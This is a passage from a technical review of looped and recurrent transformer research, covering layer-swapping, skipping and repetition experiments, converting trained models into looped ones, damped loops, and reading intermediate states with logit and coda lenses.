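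Without retraining anything, the researchers replaced one, two or three of DINOv2's layers with copies of its other layers. Accuracy held up when the replacement came from the same phase and collapsed when it came from a different one. This is the study's strongest evidence that layers within a phase are interchangeable, because the result doesn't depend on what a new block can learn.

But layers in the same phase are also closer together, so the test may partly measure distance. Replacing layer 7 with layer 6 and then with layer 8 would be fairer, because both are next to layer 7 but only layer 8 is in a different phase. The comparison of different ways to divide a network gives some independent support for the phases. For a 12-layer model fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, copies with divisions based on similarity often beat the average for ten random divisions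 by more than one standard deviation.

### Dropping layers at random

Training can make layers easier to replace with a shared block. In stochastic depth, each layer is skipped with some probability $p$ on every training step. If $p$ is 0.5, a layer's immediate predecessor is skipped half the time, so the layer has to work on states from several depths. This should make it less dependent on any one predecessor.

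Jacobs and colleagues trained image transformers from scratch on CIFAR-100 with different values of $p$, then built a three-block Raptor of each model. As $p$ rose, the states of different layers became more alike and the copies became more accurate. Classification also improved in the originals and the copies. Training became erratic when $p$ exceeded 0.6, so the researchers left those models out.

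The result gives a cause for repetition that doesn't depend on the task. Layers can become interchangeable because training forces them to work when others are missing, just as random loop counts force a looped model to give a usable answer at many stopping points. A model trained with a different recipe may therefore have a different number of phases. In a further experiment, a model became harder to copy once it began to overfit its training images.

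### Directions that settle

An ordinary network can't reach a fixed point in the strict sense, but Jacobs and colleagues looked for the nearest equivalent in DINOv2. The states keep getting longer with depth, so they divided each one by its length and followed only its direction, $\hat{x}_\ell$. They compared this with the direction after the last layer:

$$\gamma_\ell = \langle \hat{x}_\ell, \hat{x}_L \rangle$$

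The value rose along an S-shaped curve and levelled off near one in the late layers. Representations of images from the same class ended up pointing in similar directions, and different classes occupied different regions. By the late layers, the updates were confined to about six dimensions.

Growth in the state's length alone could produce some of this apparent convergence, as it did in one of Blayney and Arroyo's untrained loops. It could also partly explain why, when Jacobs and colleagues disturbed a state, its direction bent back towards the original path. An error of length 1 turns a state of length 10 by about 6 degrees. If the state grows to length 40 and the error doesn't grow, the angle falls to about 1.4 degrees, even though no layer has corrected the error.

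Growth can't explain the behaviour of the class token, a special token that gathers information about the whole image. It turned most sharply near the end, and late disturbances affected it more than early ones. The speed at which directions changed also shifted abruptly at the boundaries between phases. The late layers seem to make only small changes to most image tokens while still changing the class token substantially. This fits a few distinct phases better than one refinement step repeated throughout the network.

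### Converting language models

The usual test for language models is easier because the converted model has to predict text or solve problems well, but doesn't have to reproduce the original model's intermediate states.

One method, retrofitted recurrence, keeps some of a trained model's layers as a prelude and coda, repeats a group of middle layers, and adds the repetition gradually. McLeish and colleagues introduced it, and it produced the retrofitted Llama and OLMo models whose states settle as they loop. Sukthanker and Cameron report that converting models with about a billion parameters took around 50 billion tokens, and that looping then helped on mathematics. They describe two other conversions of similar size. *Encode, Think, Decode* looped a few middle layers of a billion-parameter OLMo model over 50 billion training tokens and found large gains in reasoning. *Closing the Loop*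 converted Qwen3-1.7B with 60–84 billion tokens. The converted model beat a copy trained on the same text without the loop, but not a larger ordinary model.

Relaxed recursive transformers, from Bae and colleagues, allow the loops to differ slightly. If $W$ is one of the shared weight matrices, loop $r$ uses

$$W_r = W + U_r V_r$$

where $U_r$ and $V_r$ are narrow matrices that belong to that loop alone. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns and a correction of rank 16, each loop adds about 66,000 numbers to the 4.2 million it shares, or 1.6%.

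At full rank, $U_r V_r$ can be any matrix, so a loop of this form could reproduce any stack of different layers exactly and would not be evidence that the layers repeat. The smaller the rank that preserves the original's performance, the more the original layers must have in common. However, relaxed recursive models also go through extensive further training, which can make the layers' functions more similar as well as reveal what they already shared.

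### GLM-5.4

In November 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a looped version of its language model GLM-5, which has about 750 billion parameters. GLM-5.4 runs 28 layers twice. These layers are in the middle of the network, according to *카파시의 질문 "검색하는 AI는 아무것도 쌓지 않는다"*, a Korean article in OhmyNews. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware, reports that GLM-5 has 78 layers. If GLM-5.4 has the same number, its unrolled depth is 106 layers, about a third more than GLM-5's.

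Z.ai converted a trained model into a looped one because its looped models trained from scratch had performed worse than ordinary ones at equal compute, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026). The company then ran a controlled comparison on a 30-billion-parameter model. Conversion clearly improved performance and added about 10% to total training compute. The largest gains were in mathematics, scientific reasoning and tasks with long inputs.

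OhmyNews reports that the 30-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 19.17% to 30.42%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is between three and four more correct answers on average. That is still large for a tenth more compute, and it shows that a loop can help a trained model much larger than most converted models.

The claims about the flagship are weaker evidence about looping. Z.ai says GLM-5.4 matches models with two to three trillion parameters. But GLM-5.4 has had more training than GLM-5 and can work with images, so comparing it with other companies' models doesn't isolate the effect of running 28 layers twice. The right comparison would be an ordinary GLM-5 with the same further training.

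Parts of GLM-5.4's design also make its second pass different from its first. *Yapay zekâda ezber bozan mimari*, a Turkish report by DonanımHaber, describes a mechanism that adjusts how much each token's state changes, so that harder tokens can receive larger updates. A model with this mechanism could learn to make little use of the second pass where repetition would do harm.

The second pass also reuses the first pass's choice of which distant tokens to attend to, along with their stored keys and values. It makes new keys and values only for a window of nearby text. This saves memory when the input runs to a million tokens, but it means GLM-5.4's second pass can only reweight the distant tokens that the first pass selected, not select new ones. In the graph-walking models, by contrast, the same weights performed different operations by attending to different places.

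DonanımHaber adds that converting a trained transformer into a loop beat training a loop from scratch with the same compute. So a stack trained to run once seems to learn something useful that training in a loop doesn't find as easily. Layers that are free to differ at first may specialise, then adapt to a second pass while staying specialised. If so, conversion could succeed even if the original layers weren't alike.

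### Identically trained twins

In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron compared every looped model with a control model that was trained identically but ran each layer once, to separate the effect of the loop from that of further training.

They used three sizes of Qwen3.5, an ordinary language model, and ran about a quarter of the layers one extra time. The short fine-tune trained each model on 100 million tokens of worked reasoning, and the long one used 400–464 million. Another method combined small low-rank adjustments with reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for correct answers. Each score below is an average over two, three or five tests, so scores are comparable only within a row.

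| Model | Further training | Tests | Twin | Looped |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.8B | Short fine-tune | 2 | 44.2% | 48.3% |
| 4B | Short fine-tune | 2 | 82.7% | 82.3% |
| 9B | Short fine-tune | 2 | 86.5% | 85.9% |
| 4B | Reinforcement learning | 3 | 65.1% | 66.3% |
| 9B | Reinforcement learning | 3 | 71.9% | 72.5% |
| 4B | Long fine-tune | 5 | 59.7% | 59.7% |
| 9B | Long fine-tune | 5 | 67.6% | 66.3% |

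The smallest model gained significantly in all four training runs, but none of the differences at 4B and 9B was statistically significant.

The small model often repeated itself until it ran out of space to answer. The loop made this less common, which explains part of the model's gain and has little to do with better reasoning. Forcing the unlooped twin to stop reasoning and write an answer 512 tokens before the limit raised its score from about 44% to 54%, well above the looped model without the rule. When both models used the rule, the looped one still beat the best unlooped result for the same or less compute, by 57.3% to 54.8%. That lead came from grade-school maths problems, with no clear difference on harder ones. The lead grew to about four points when the models also had three times as much fine-tuning data.

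The larger models' failure to gain isn't a sign that the tests were too easy. After the long fine-tune, the 9B model beat the 4B model by more than 12 points on each of two mathematics competitions. Sukthanker and Cameron used the gap between the sizes to estimate what a loop should be worth. Across five tests, the 9B model scored 7.9 points higher with about 2.25 times the parameters, and the loop multiplied the cost per token by 1.29. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of compute, then the loop should add about

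$$\frac{\log 1.29}{\log 2.25} \times 7.9 \approx 2.5 \text{ points}$$

The measured effect at 4B was zero, give or take 1.1 points. Two models are weak evidence for a scaling rule, but the test was precise enough to detect a gain of that size.

Training may not have rewarded the model for using its second pass, so the researchers trained the 4B model with a reward for making the correct answer more likely after two passes than after one. Another term in the loss kept its one-pass output close to the original model's. When this training came after the reasoning fine-tune, the looped model scored 51.0% and its unlooped control 60.3%, and each additional pass made the looped model worse. When the training came before the fine-tune, the looped model scored 58.7% and the control 59.2%. A layer group already tuned for reasoning in one pass was evidently hard to adapt to two.

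### How much training a loop needs

The negative results come from short training runs. Successful conversions mostly used about a hundred times as many tokens.

| Conversion | Model size | Training tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Retrofitted recurrence | 1B | about 50 billion |
| *Encode, Think, Decode* | 1B | 50 billion |
| *Closing the Loop* | 1.7B | 60–84 billion |
| TaH2 | 1.7–8B | 3.4–16 billion |
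| Sukthanker and Cameron, fine-tuning | 0.8–9B | up to 0.5 billion |
| Sukthanker and Cameron, continued pretraining | 0.8B and 4B | up to 5.2 billion |

TaH2 is a partial exception because it improved with a smaller training budget. It learns to loop only on tokens that benefit. Looping every token may need more training because the model has to learn not to worsen predictions that were already good after one pass.

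Sukthanker and Cameron's longer runs show the effect of training most directly. They continued training the 0.8B and 4B models on web pages and mathematical text, with and without a loop. Within 25–50 million tokens, the looped model's second pass improved on its first. The model with a loop needed about 500 million tokens to predict text better than the model without one. A fine-tune of 100 million tokens could easily end before that point, though this can't explain why the 0.8B model gained from it.

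They expressed the advantage as an exchange rate, which is the number of tokens the twin would need to match the looped model divided by the number the looped model used. For the 0.8B model, the rate was 0.90 after 150 million tokens, 1.10 after 1.5 billion and 1.18 after 5 billion. The twin would therefore need about 5.9 billion tokens to match a looped model trained on 5 billion.

Looped training also takes 1.16 to 1.25 times as much compute per token, depending on how one counts. At 5 billion tokens, the loop's benefit nearly offset this extra compute. If the exchange rate kept rising at its latest pace, the benefit would exceed even the highest estimate of the extra compute at around 15 billion tokens. That is a rough extrapolation from one model size, but it makes the success of conversions with 50 billion tokens unsurprising. However, better prediction didn't lead to a better final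 model. After the extra pretraining and a short fine-tune, the looped 0.8B model scored 37.6% and its twin 31.6%, both below the scores they reached without the extra pretraining. The looped model may lead partly because the extra pretraining data harmed it less.

Model size alone doesn't seem to be the obstacle, given Z.ai's result at 30 billion parameters. A tenth of the training compute for a model of that size would normally cover tens of billions of tokens, far more than the 4B and 9B models were trained on. The placement of the loop may matter too. The long fine-tunes repeated layers near the start of the network, which a search based on prediction quality had selected, whereas the successful conversions repeated middle layers.

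A loop that works after 100 million tokens of training is better evidence that layers repeat an operation than one that needs 50 billion, because the layers have had less opportunity to change. By that standard, only the 0.8B model gives the claim any support. Its layers could benefit from a second pass almost immediately, while those of the 4B and 9B models couldn't. Sukthanker and Cameron don't settle why. The 0.8B model has only 24 layers, compared with 32 in the others, so it may have had too few, in which case even an imperfect extra step could help.

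## What happens when an ordinary model's layers are repeated, skipped or swapped?

Even brief fine-tuning lets layers adapt to a loop. Researchers can rule this out by freezing a trained model's weights and changing only which layers run, how often and in what order. This tests what the layers can already do, but it also gives them hidden states that didn't occur in training, so a failure can have several causes.

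Trained language models usually still work when a middle layer is removed or two neighbouring layers are swapped. Repeating layers does much more damage. Some models improve slightly when each extra pass applies only a fraction of its usual update, but others don't improve at all.

### What each change would show

Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 0, and the right answer is 10. In one four-layer network, each layer refines the answer by moving the state half the remaining distance to 10. In another, the layers add 1, 2, 3 and 4, so each makes a contribution that no other layer makes.

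| Network | Unchanged | Third layer skipped | Second and third swapped | Third layer repeated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Each layer moves halfway to 10 | 9.38 | 8.75 | 9.38 | 9.69 |
| Layers add 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 13 |

Swapping layers doesn't change either network's answer, and skipping a layer makes both answers worse. Only repeating a layer distinguishes the two networks, because it improves the answer of the network that refines and makes the other network's answer overshoot.

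### Deleting and swapping layers

Belrose and colleagues deleted a transformer's layers one at a time. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other barely raised perplexity. ResNets behave much the same way.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The altered models generally kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy. But changing the first layer ruined the output, as did swapping the last two layers of Pythia.

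Lad and colleagues found that swapping two middle layers (for example, running them in the order 1-2-4-3-5) did less harm than deleting one (1-2-4-5). Layer 3 evidently still did something useful when it ran one place late, on a state that already contained layer 4's update.

This doesn't mean that the two layers do similar work. If layer $a$ changes the state too little to affect what layer $b$ computes, then

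$$h + F_a(h) + F_b(h + F_a(h)) \approx h + F_a(h) + F_b(h)$$

and the right-hand side is the same in either order. One layer could be recalling a capital city while the other keeps track of an open quotation mark. Lad and colleagues conclude only that some operations commute, meaning that their order doesn't matter.

One proposed explanation for the robustness is redundancy. Residual connections may let training build many shallow sub-networks that each contribute to the output, so losing one rarely changes the result. GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia, perhaps because its training used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages duplication. GPT-2's layers also hold fewer parameters, so deleting one removes less.

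Refinement would also make a model robust to skipped layers, because if each layer removes part of the remaining error, later layers can make up for a missing step. In the network where each layer moves the state halfway to 10, skipping the third layer makes the fourth move the state by 1.25 instead of 0.625. If the layers instead cast independent votes, the remaining layers would contribute the same amounts as before. Final accuracy alone can't distinguish the two cases, because a model can survive a deletion either way.

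Redundancy would also mean that models don't fully use all their layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) raised this question, and a follow-up, *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025), found under-used depth across model sizes, training methods and task demands. The follow-up tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including base models, models trained to follow instructions, and models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Models of the same size have the same architecture, so differences between them come from training.

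The follow-up measured effective depth with the logit lens and cosine similarities in the residual stream, and called for better-validated measures. A layer may seem idle on these measures while preparing information for a later one. Under-used depth also fits both explanations, because late layers have little left to do if earlier ones have already refined the answer.

### Running layers out of order or side by side

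In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) made larger changes to the middle of Llama2-7B, a 32-layer language model. Its scores fell gradually as they skipped more middle layers. Running the same layers in reverse or random order did less harm than skipping them, so the layers could still contribute when their input came from a different depth than in training. Random order did better than reverse order, possibly because it keeps some pairs of layers in their original sequence.

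They also ran the middle layers side by side. All $M$ layers received the same state, and the average of their outputs went on to the rest of the network:

$$x \leftarrow x + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} F_i(x)$$

Scores again fell gradually, except on grade-school maths problems, where they fell steeply. In one answer, the altered model set up the right multiplication but calculated 3 × $16.50 as $50.50 instead of $49.50. Sun and colleagues found that layer order mattered more for mathematics and reasoning than for commonsense questions, which suggests that some step-by-step work happens within a single forward pass.

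The least harmful change was to run this averaged group three times, feeding its output back in each time. The best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to $M$. Going by the formula, this may be because averaging divides the layers' combined update by $M$, so it takes about $M$ passes to restore its full size. This loop is made from an ordinary model without retraining, but it still contains every middle layer. Its success therefore shows that the order of the layers matters fairly little for many tasks, but not whether one layer could replace another.

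### Repeating a layer

To test that directly, Sun and colleagues replaced a run of middle layers with copies of the centre layer. This did more harm than any of their other changes. Scores fell quickly towards the level of random guessing, and were far below those of models that skipped the same layers. Both versions lacked the same original layers, so the copies must have done damage. The repeated layer pushed the states away from those that later layers normally receive.

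This is strong evidence against the claim that the middle layers of Llama2-7B do nearly the same thing. In the image model DINOv2, by contrast, layers from the same phase could replace one another without much harm, though that test replaced at most three layers.

A milder test keeps every original layer and repeats some of them. When Sun and colleagues repeated Llama2-7B's layers two or three times, it still scored below the unchanged model. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) tried every range of neighbouring layers in Gemma 2 2B, running each range three times and testing the model on WinoGrande. Every version scored below the unchanged model's 68.75%, and some fell almost to chance.

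Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, also found that plain repetition usually made performance worse. Four passes through a group of middle layers in Qwen3-0.6B raised perplexity on LAMBADA from about 13 to 1,054. One of their tables lists a gain of 0.51 points for two plain passes in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but the same figure appears elsewhere for a gentler form of repetition, so this may be a labelling error.

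Chen and colleagues had expected repeating layers to be safe because deleting middle layers usually is. That reasoning has some merit for a single extra pass. In the adding network, skipping the third layer makes the answer 3 too low, and repeating it once makes it 3 too high. But each further pass adds another 3, while a layer can be deleted only once.

### Filling a shortened model with copies

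Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Depth Truncation*, removed the later layers of models and replaced them with copies of the last layer kept. Keeping only the first 14 of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's 28 layers raised its perplexity to about 13,000. Repeating the fourteenth layer to bring the total back to 28 layer applications raised perplexity to 3.7 million.

The shortened model was already useless, so this result provides little evidence about how repetition affects a working model. But copies also hurt performance at almost every other length, in both Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B. The exceptions occurred when at most two layers were missing.

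Looped models degraded much more smoothly. Cutting Huginn from 32 loops to 16 raised its loss by less than 0.002 nats. Dau and colleagues also tested Sona, a 543-million-parameter looped model with two shared blocks that each run four times. Its loss was 1.22 nats at full depth and 2.64 after a single block application. Repeating that application eight times lowered the loss to 1.96, which reversed nearly half of the increase.

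The comparison with ordinary models isn't quite fair. Huginn kept its coda when it ran fewer loops, but the shortened ordinary models lost their last layers, which prepare the state for output. Huginn was also trained with random loop counts, and its state had nearly stopped changing by the sixteenth loop.

Removing layers can also cause the output layer to assign probabilities with too much or too little confidence. Adjusting a single number, the temperature, can correct part of this by spreading the probabilities out or concentrating them. On general text, fitting a new temperature removed 16.5% of the loss gap between the shortened and full versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. That part of the gap came from poor calibration, so a rise in loss after removing layers overstates how much useful computation those layers did.

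Training can change this sensitivity quickly. Dau and colleagues trained Sona for 1,000 more steps, stopping it after a random number of block applications each time. The loss gap between one application and eight fell from 1.40 to 0.12 nats, whereas the same amount of extra training at full depth left the gap at 1.39. As with stochastic depth, a model's tolerance of missing computation can come from how it was trained.

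They also added a small random disturbance to the state partway through each model and tracked its size. It grew by about 1% per layer in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 6% per layer in Qwen3-1.7B, but shrank by about 11% per loop in Huginn. Huginn's loops therefore correct such errors, as steps towards a fixed point should, while the ordinary layers don't seem to. A growing residual stream could still make the disturbance matter less, as in DINOv2.

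### Smaller steps instead of more steps

Chen and colleagues found a way to repeat layers without overshooting. They choose a group of neighbouring layers $g$, usually four near the middle, and run it $K$ times. Each pass moves the state only part of the way to the group's output:

$$x \leftarrow x + \frac{1}{K}\bigl(g(x) - x\bigr)$$

A damped update applies only part of a layer's change on each pass. For example, if a layer moves the state halfway to 10 on each pass, starting from 0, one undamped pass gives 5 and a second gives 7.5. If damping halves each change, the first pass gives 2.5 and the second gives 4.375, so two damped passes move the state slightly less than one undamped pass.

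Undamped repetition adds steps, which should help if the layers refine the answer and haven't finished. Damped repetition takes roughly the same total step in smaller parts, recalculating the direction after each part. This tests whether the original step was too coarse. A model can pass this test without refining anything. For example, if a layer always adds 3, three damped repetitions add 1 each, so the result is unchanged.

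The damped update comes from reading layers as steps in the solution of a differential equation. The equation

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = F(x)$$

specifies how fast $x$ changes at every point. Euler's method follows the solution approximately by moving in a straight line for a short time $s$ and then recalculating the speed:

$$x \leftarrow x + sF(x)$$

A residual layer has this form with $s = 1$, and so does a group of layers if $F(x) = g(x) - x$. In this reading, an ordinary pass goes from time 0 to time 1 in one coarse step, and $K$ damped passes reach time 1 in finer steps. If the $K$ passes are undamped, they continue to time $K$, and the later layers receive a state they were not trained on.

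The form alone is not evidence that a transformer follows a smooth path, because any function $g(x)$ can be written as $x + (g(x) - x)$. There is also no clear reason why a more accurate solution should help, since training fitted the later layers to the result of the coarse step. In the example, the exact solution at time 1 is about 3.93, so finer steps move the state away from 5, the value the later layers were fitted to.

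A small demonstration network built by Chen and colleagues shows this problem. The unchanged network had an error of 0.015, which rose to 0.36 with two damped passes and 1.04 with eight. Without damping, the error was 2.88 with two passes and 335 with eight. Damping avoided most of the harm, but following the equation more closely still made the predictions worse.

More accurate solvers didn't help language models either. The midpoint, Heun and fourth-order Runge–Kutta methods estimate the rate of change at several points within each step. On Qwen3-1.7B, they averaged 0.65 to 0.92 points lower across 16 tests than two damped Euler steps. Chen and colleagues conclude that the repeated layers do not behave like a smooth differential equation. Anderson acceleration, a method for reaching fixed points faster, did up to 18 points worse, which they take as a sign that the layers do not form a contraction.

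Their final recipe also mixes in the result of the ordinary pass:

$$x_{\text{out}} = \beta\,g(x_0) + (1-\beta)\,x_K$$

Here $x_0$ is the state before the repeated layers and $x_K$ is the state after $K$ damped passes. With $\beta = 0.5$, half the output is what the unchanged model would have produced. The method may work mainly because it makes small changes, regardless of the merits of the differential equation that inspired it.

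### How much the damped loop helps

Chen and colleagues tested seven model families. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge.

| Model | Test | Unchanged | Damped loop | Gain in points |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | MMLU-Pro | 57.1% | 59.8% | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | GPQA | 33.7% | 35.7% | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | CommonsenseQA | 78.9% | 79.9% | 1.1 |
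| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPQA | 37.3% | 37.5% | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | CommonsenseQA | 78.7% | 79.9% | 1.1 |

The gain on GPQA nearly disappeared in the larger model, but the gain on CommonsenseQA did not. GPQA has only 448 questions, of which the smaller model got nine more right and the larger model one more. These results are too few to show how the benefit changes with size. The larger model also differs in design, because it is a mixture of experts.

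Across 45 combinations of model and test, 27 improved by more than 0.3 points, 12 changed by less than that, and six got worse. The detailed results list the best setting found for each combination, with different layers and loop counts, although Chen and colleagues describe their recipe as fixed. Picking the best setting tends to exaggerate gains. In Qwen3-0.6B, for instance, one choice of layers raised the average on the 16 tests by 1.33 points but lowered the score on the full MMLU by 1.21.

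The results for Qwen3-30B-A3B are more convincing because Chen and colleagues fixed the settings before they scored any test. All eight accuracy scores rose, though only by 0.2 to 1.1 points.

Mixture-of-experts models need a different kind of repetition. When the whole group of layers runs again, the state has changed slightly, so each layer may send a token to different small networks. If it does, the second pass performs a different computation with the same stored weights. Chen and colleagues got better results by running each layer several times before moving to the next, keeping the layer's first choice of networks for every repeat. On ARC-Challenge, this turned a 1.45-point loss into a 0.51-point gain for Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model.

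Lys and colleagues limited the change in another way. After each pass $t$, they averaged the new state with all the earlier ones, including the unchanged model's state $h^{(0)}$:

$$\hat{h}^{(t)} = \frac{1}{t+1}\sum_{i=0}^{t} h^{(i)}$$

The next pass starts from this average. In Gemma 2 2B, repeating layers 10 to 13 this way raised accuracy on WinoGrande from 68.75% to 69.53%. The researchers had chosen those layers using WinoGrande itself, then kept the same layers for the other tests. Accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 25.0% to 26.0%, while accuracy on ARC-Easy fell slightly. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma gained at most about a third of a percentage point, and the results for Llama-3-8B were mixed.

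Nearly all these gains were smaller than the stated margins of error, which were about 1.3 points on WinoGrande. Those margins apply to each score separately, though, and a question-by-question comparison could detect smaller differences. Lys and colleagues also tried random noise of the same size in place of the change the loop made. The noisy versions usually did slightly worse than the averaged loops, so the direction of the change may matter as well as its size.

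*Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models*, an October 2026 blog post by the company Digisensus, reports no reliable gain from Chen and colleagues' method in Qwen3.8-27B or in a 125-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. In Qwen3.8-27B, damping did less harm than plain repetition. The post is weak evidence on its own, and most layers in both models keep a running memory that the original method wasn't designed for. But its result is consistent with the twin comparison at 4 and 9 billion parameters, in which extra passes brought no clear gain even after training.

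The post also describes how a change in the format of a model's replies can look like better knowledge. Looping made the larger model more likely to begin its reply with an answer letter, which raised the probability of both the right letter and the wrong ones. When Digisensus compared only the letters with one another, the apparent improvement almost disappeared.

### Models that predict from tables

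Rezaei Balef and colleagues ran similar tests on six transformers that make predictions from tables. Such a model might take the records of patients with known diagnoses and predict a new patient's diagnosis. Skipping an early layer usually did the most harm, and skipping a middle or late one did little, much as in language models.

The other changes had almost the opposite effects from those in language models. Repeating certain layers slightly improved two of the six models, while swapping layers generally hurt. Swapping layers that performed the same function would change nothing, so a layer in these models may refine the state in a way that suits its position. Rezaei Balef and colleagues also point out that a swap disturbs two layers at once, which may make it harder for later layers to recover.

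To observe that recovery, they trained a separate readout for each layer and skipped one layer at a time. When they skipped a middle or late layer, the readings often got worse and then returned to normal over the next few layers. When they skipped the first layer, the readings generally didn't recover. Later layers can evidently supply what some missing layers would have added, which is closer to refinement than merely continuing to work without them. The later layers could either do the missing computation themselves or already hold a duplicate of the missing information.

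Rezaei Balef and colleagues trained three small models from scratch: one with six different layers, one with a single layer, and one that ran a single layer up to six times. The looped model performed almost as well as the six-layer model with about a fifth of the parameters, while the single layer run once was clearly worse. They conclude that depth helps such models mainly by allowing iteration. But similar performance doesn't show that the six-layer model repeats one operation, and swapping layers harmed the larger models, which suggests that their layers perform different operations.

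## Can the state after each loop be read and changed?

Researchers can read some of the information in a looped model's states, and can sometimes edit it to get the answer they intended. Skipping or repeating layers tests whether a model still works, but doesn't identify that information. Reading and editing work best in small models trained on tasks whose intermediate results the researchers already know. In looped language models, the state after a loop is easy to read as a guess at the next token if training rewarded such guesses, but the guess doesn't show how the model reached it.

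### One block with many uses

A looped model has fewer distinct weights to study than an ordinary model of the same unrolled depth. Its states are also easier to compare because every loop ends at the same point in the network. Olszowiec and colleagues note that the model's own output path can therefore decode the state after each loop, whereas the logit lens applies an ordinary model's output layer to states from depths that layer never received in training. Wang and Reid found that the matrices they computed for one loop of Huginn nearly matched those for another, so analysing one loop could save work on the rest.

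One set of weights can have several uses. In the letter-passing task from *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, the same attention heads in Ouro attended to different positions in different loops, so deleting one head would remove all its uses at once. Edits to the state are also hard to follow because every later loop passes them through the whole block again, which can amplify or undo them.

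Attention heads seem to change function less when the model runs without steering. Olszowiec and colleagues found that, across loops, a head changed by only 0.02 times the typical difference between two heads in the retrofitted OLMo, and by 0.44 times in Ouro-1.4B. But they measured only the last layer of each block, and a head could behave the same way in general while retrieving a different fact in each loop.

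### Two readings of the same state

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden intermediate steps in Huginn in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*. They gave it questions such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?", told it to give only the final answer, and ran it for 16 loops. If Huginn computed the answer in steps, the intermediate result should become readable before the final one.

They read each state in two ways. One was the logit lens, which goes straight to the output layer. The other, the coda lens, first passes the state through Huginn's two coda layers, $C$:

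$$\text{CodaLens}(h) = \text{Norm}\big(C(\text{Norm}(h))\big)\,W_U$$

The two lenses gave different results. The logit lens often produced numbers after each of the first three layers of the shared block, but almost none after the fourth. The coda lens produced numbers nearly every time after the fourth layer and almost never after the first two. For one state after the fourth layer, the logit lens's top readings included "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens gave the digits 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. Someone using only the logit lens might conclude that the state had nothing to do with arithmetic.

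Only the fourth layer's output normally goes to the coda, and it also feeds the next loop. Lu and colleagues suggest that this double role gives it an unusual form. Whether or not they are right, a lens that works on one layer of a shared block may fail on the next.

Lu and colleagues then followed 67 questions that Huginn had answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. Both digits rose quickly in the rankings during the first few loops, with the final answer generally ahead of the intermediate result. In most examples the two switched order at around the sixth loop, a reversal they leave for later work. They found no clear sign that Huginn worked through one step and then the next.

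The test could easily have missed such steps, though. Huginn answered only 19% of the full set correctly, so it may rarely have used a working procedure that the test could find. The test also compared the intermediate result with the word "the", which almost any digit should outrank in an arithmetic question. Comparing the result with unrelated digits would have shown whether it stood out.

Huginn's scores also suggest that it does little multi-step arithmetic without writing out the steps. When it had to answer grade-school maths problems directly, its accuracy was 3.1% with four loops and 4.9% with 32, and using up to 256 loops brought no further gain. When it wrote out its steps and used 64 loops, it scored 24.9% or 38.1%, depending on how strictly the answers were marked.

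### Watching an answer change

Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, read Huginn only at the ends of loops and only through the coda, the combination that works best in Lu and colleagues' tests. So each reading is the prediction Huginn would have made if it had stopped after that loop. They ran 30 loops on 260 four-option multiple-choice questions and repeated every question with the options in 25 different orders.

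When asked what starfish are classified as, Huginn at first spread its probability over the options, then favoured "fish", and finally "echinoderm". In 32% of cases, it favoured one answer for at least three loops in a row and later switched to another for at least three. 72% of the time, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. Chance would give about a third, because the table of abandoned answers covers only the three wrong options.

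Accuracy was 34% higher in the cases where Huginn switched than in those where it didn't, but the two groups contain different cases, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of switching. Only 52% of the switches ended on the correct answer. Replacing the wrong options with implausible ones gives better evidence that the loops respond to difficulty, because the question stays the same. Huginn's predictions took 54% more loops to stop changing with the plausible options than with the implausible ones.

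The readings show which answer was ahead after each loop, but not why "echinoderm" overtook "fish". The curve would look the same whether Huginn retrieved a fact about starfish and ruled out "fish", or a weaker association with "echinoderm" took longer to build up. The readings therefore don't settle whether this sequence of predictions is the reasoning itself, as Cui and Ye conclude.

### What supervision makes readable

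Huginn was trained with random loop counts, so its coda learned to make predictions from states at many depths. Ouro's deep supervision trains the output layer directly on the state after each loop. When Wang and Reid applied that layer to the state at the end of each loop, the token the model eventually produced had an average probability of 0.61–0.65. States can be read this way only where the model was trained for it. One layer before the end of Ouro's last loop, the top-ranked token matched the final one only 71% of the time. In Huginn, applying the output layer directly to the state gave the next token an average probability of 0.02–0.045 through most of the loops, compared with 0.47 after the coda.

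These models differ in many ways besides supervision. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, made a closer comparison by training matched pairs of small models to memorise invented biographies. They measured how much each loop's state revealed about a fact, such as a person's birth city:

$$M = \log_2 K - \text{CE}$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible answers and CE is the cross-entropy in bits, which is the average of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the reading gives to the right answer. With 200 possible cities, $\log_2 K$ is 7.64. If the reading always gives the right city a probability of one half, the cross-entropy is one bit and $M$ is 6.64.

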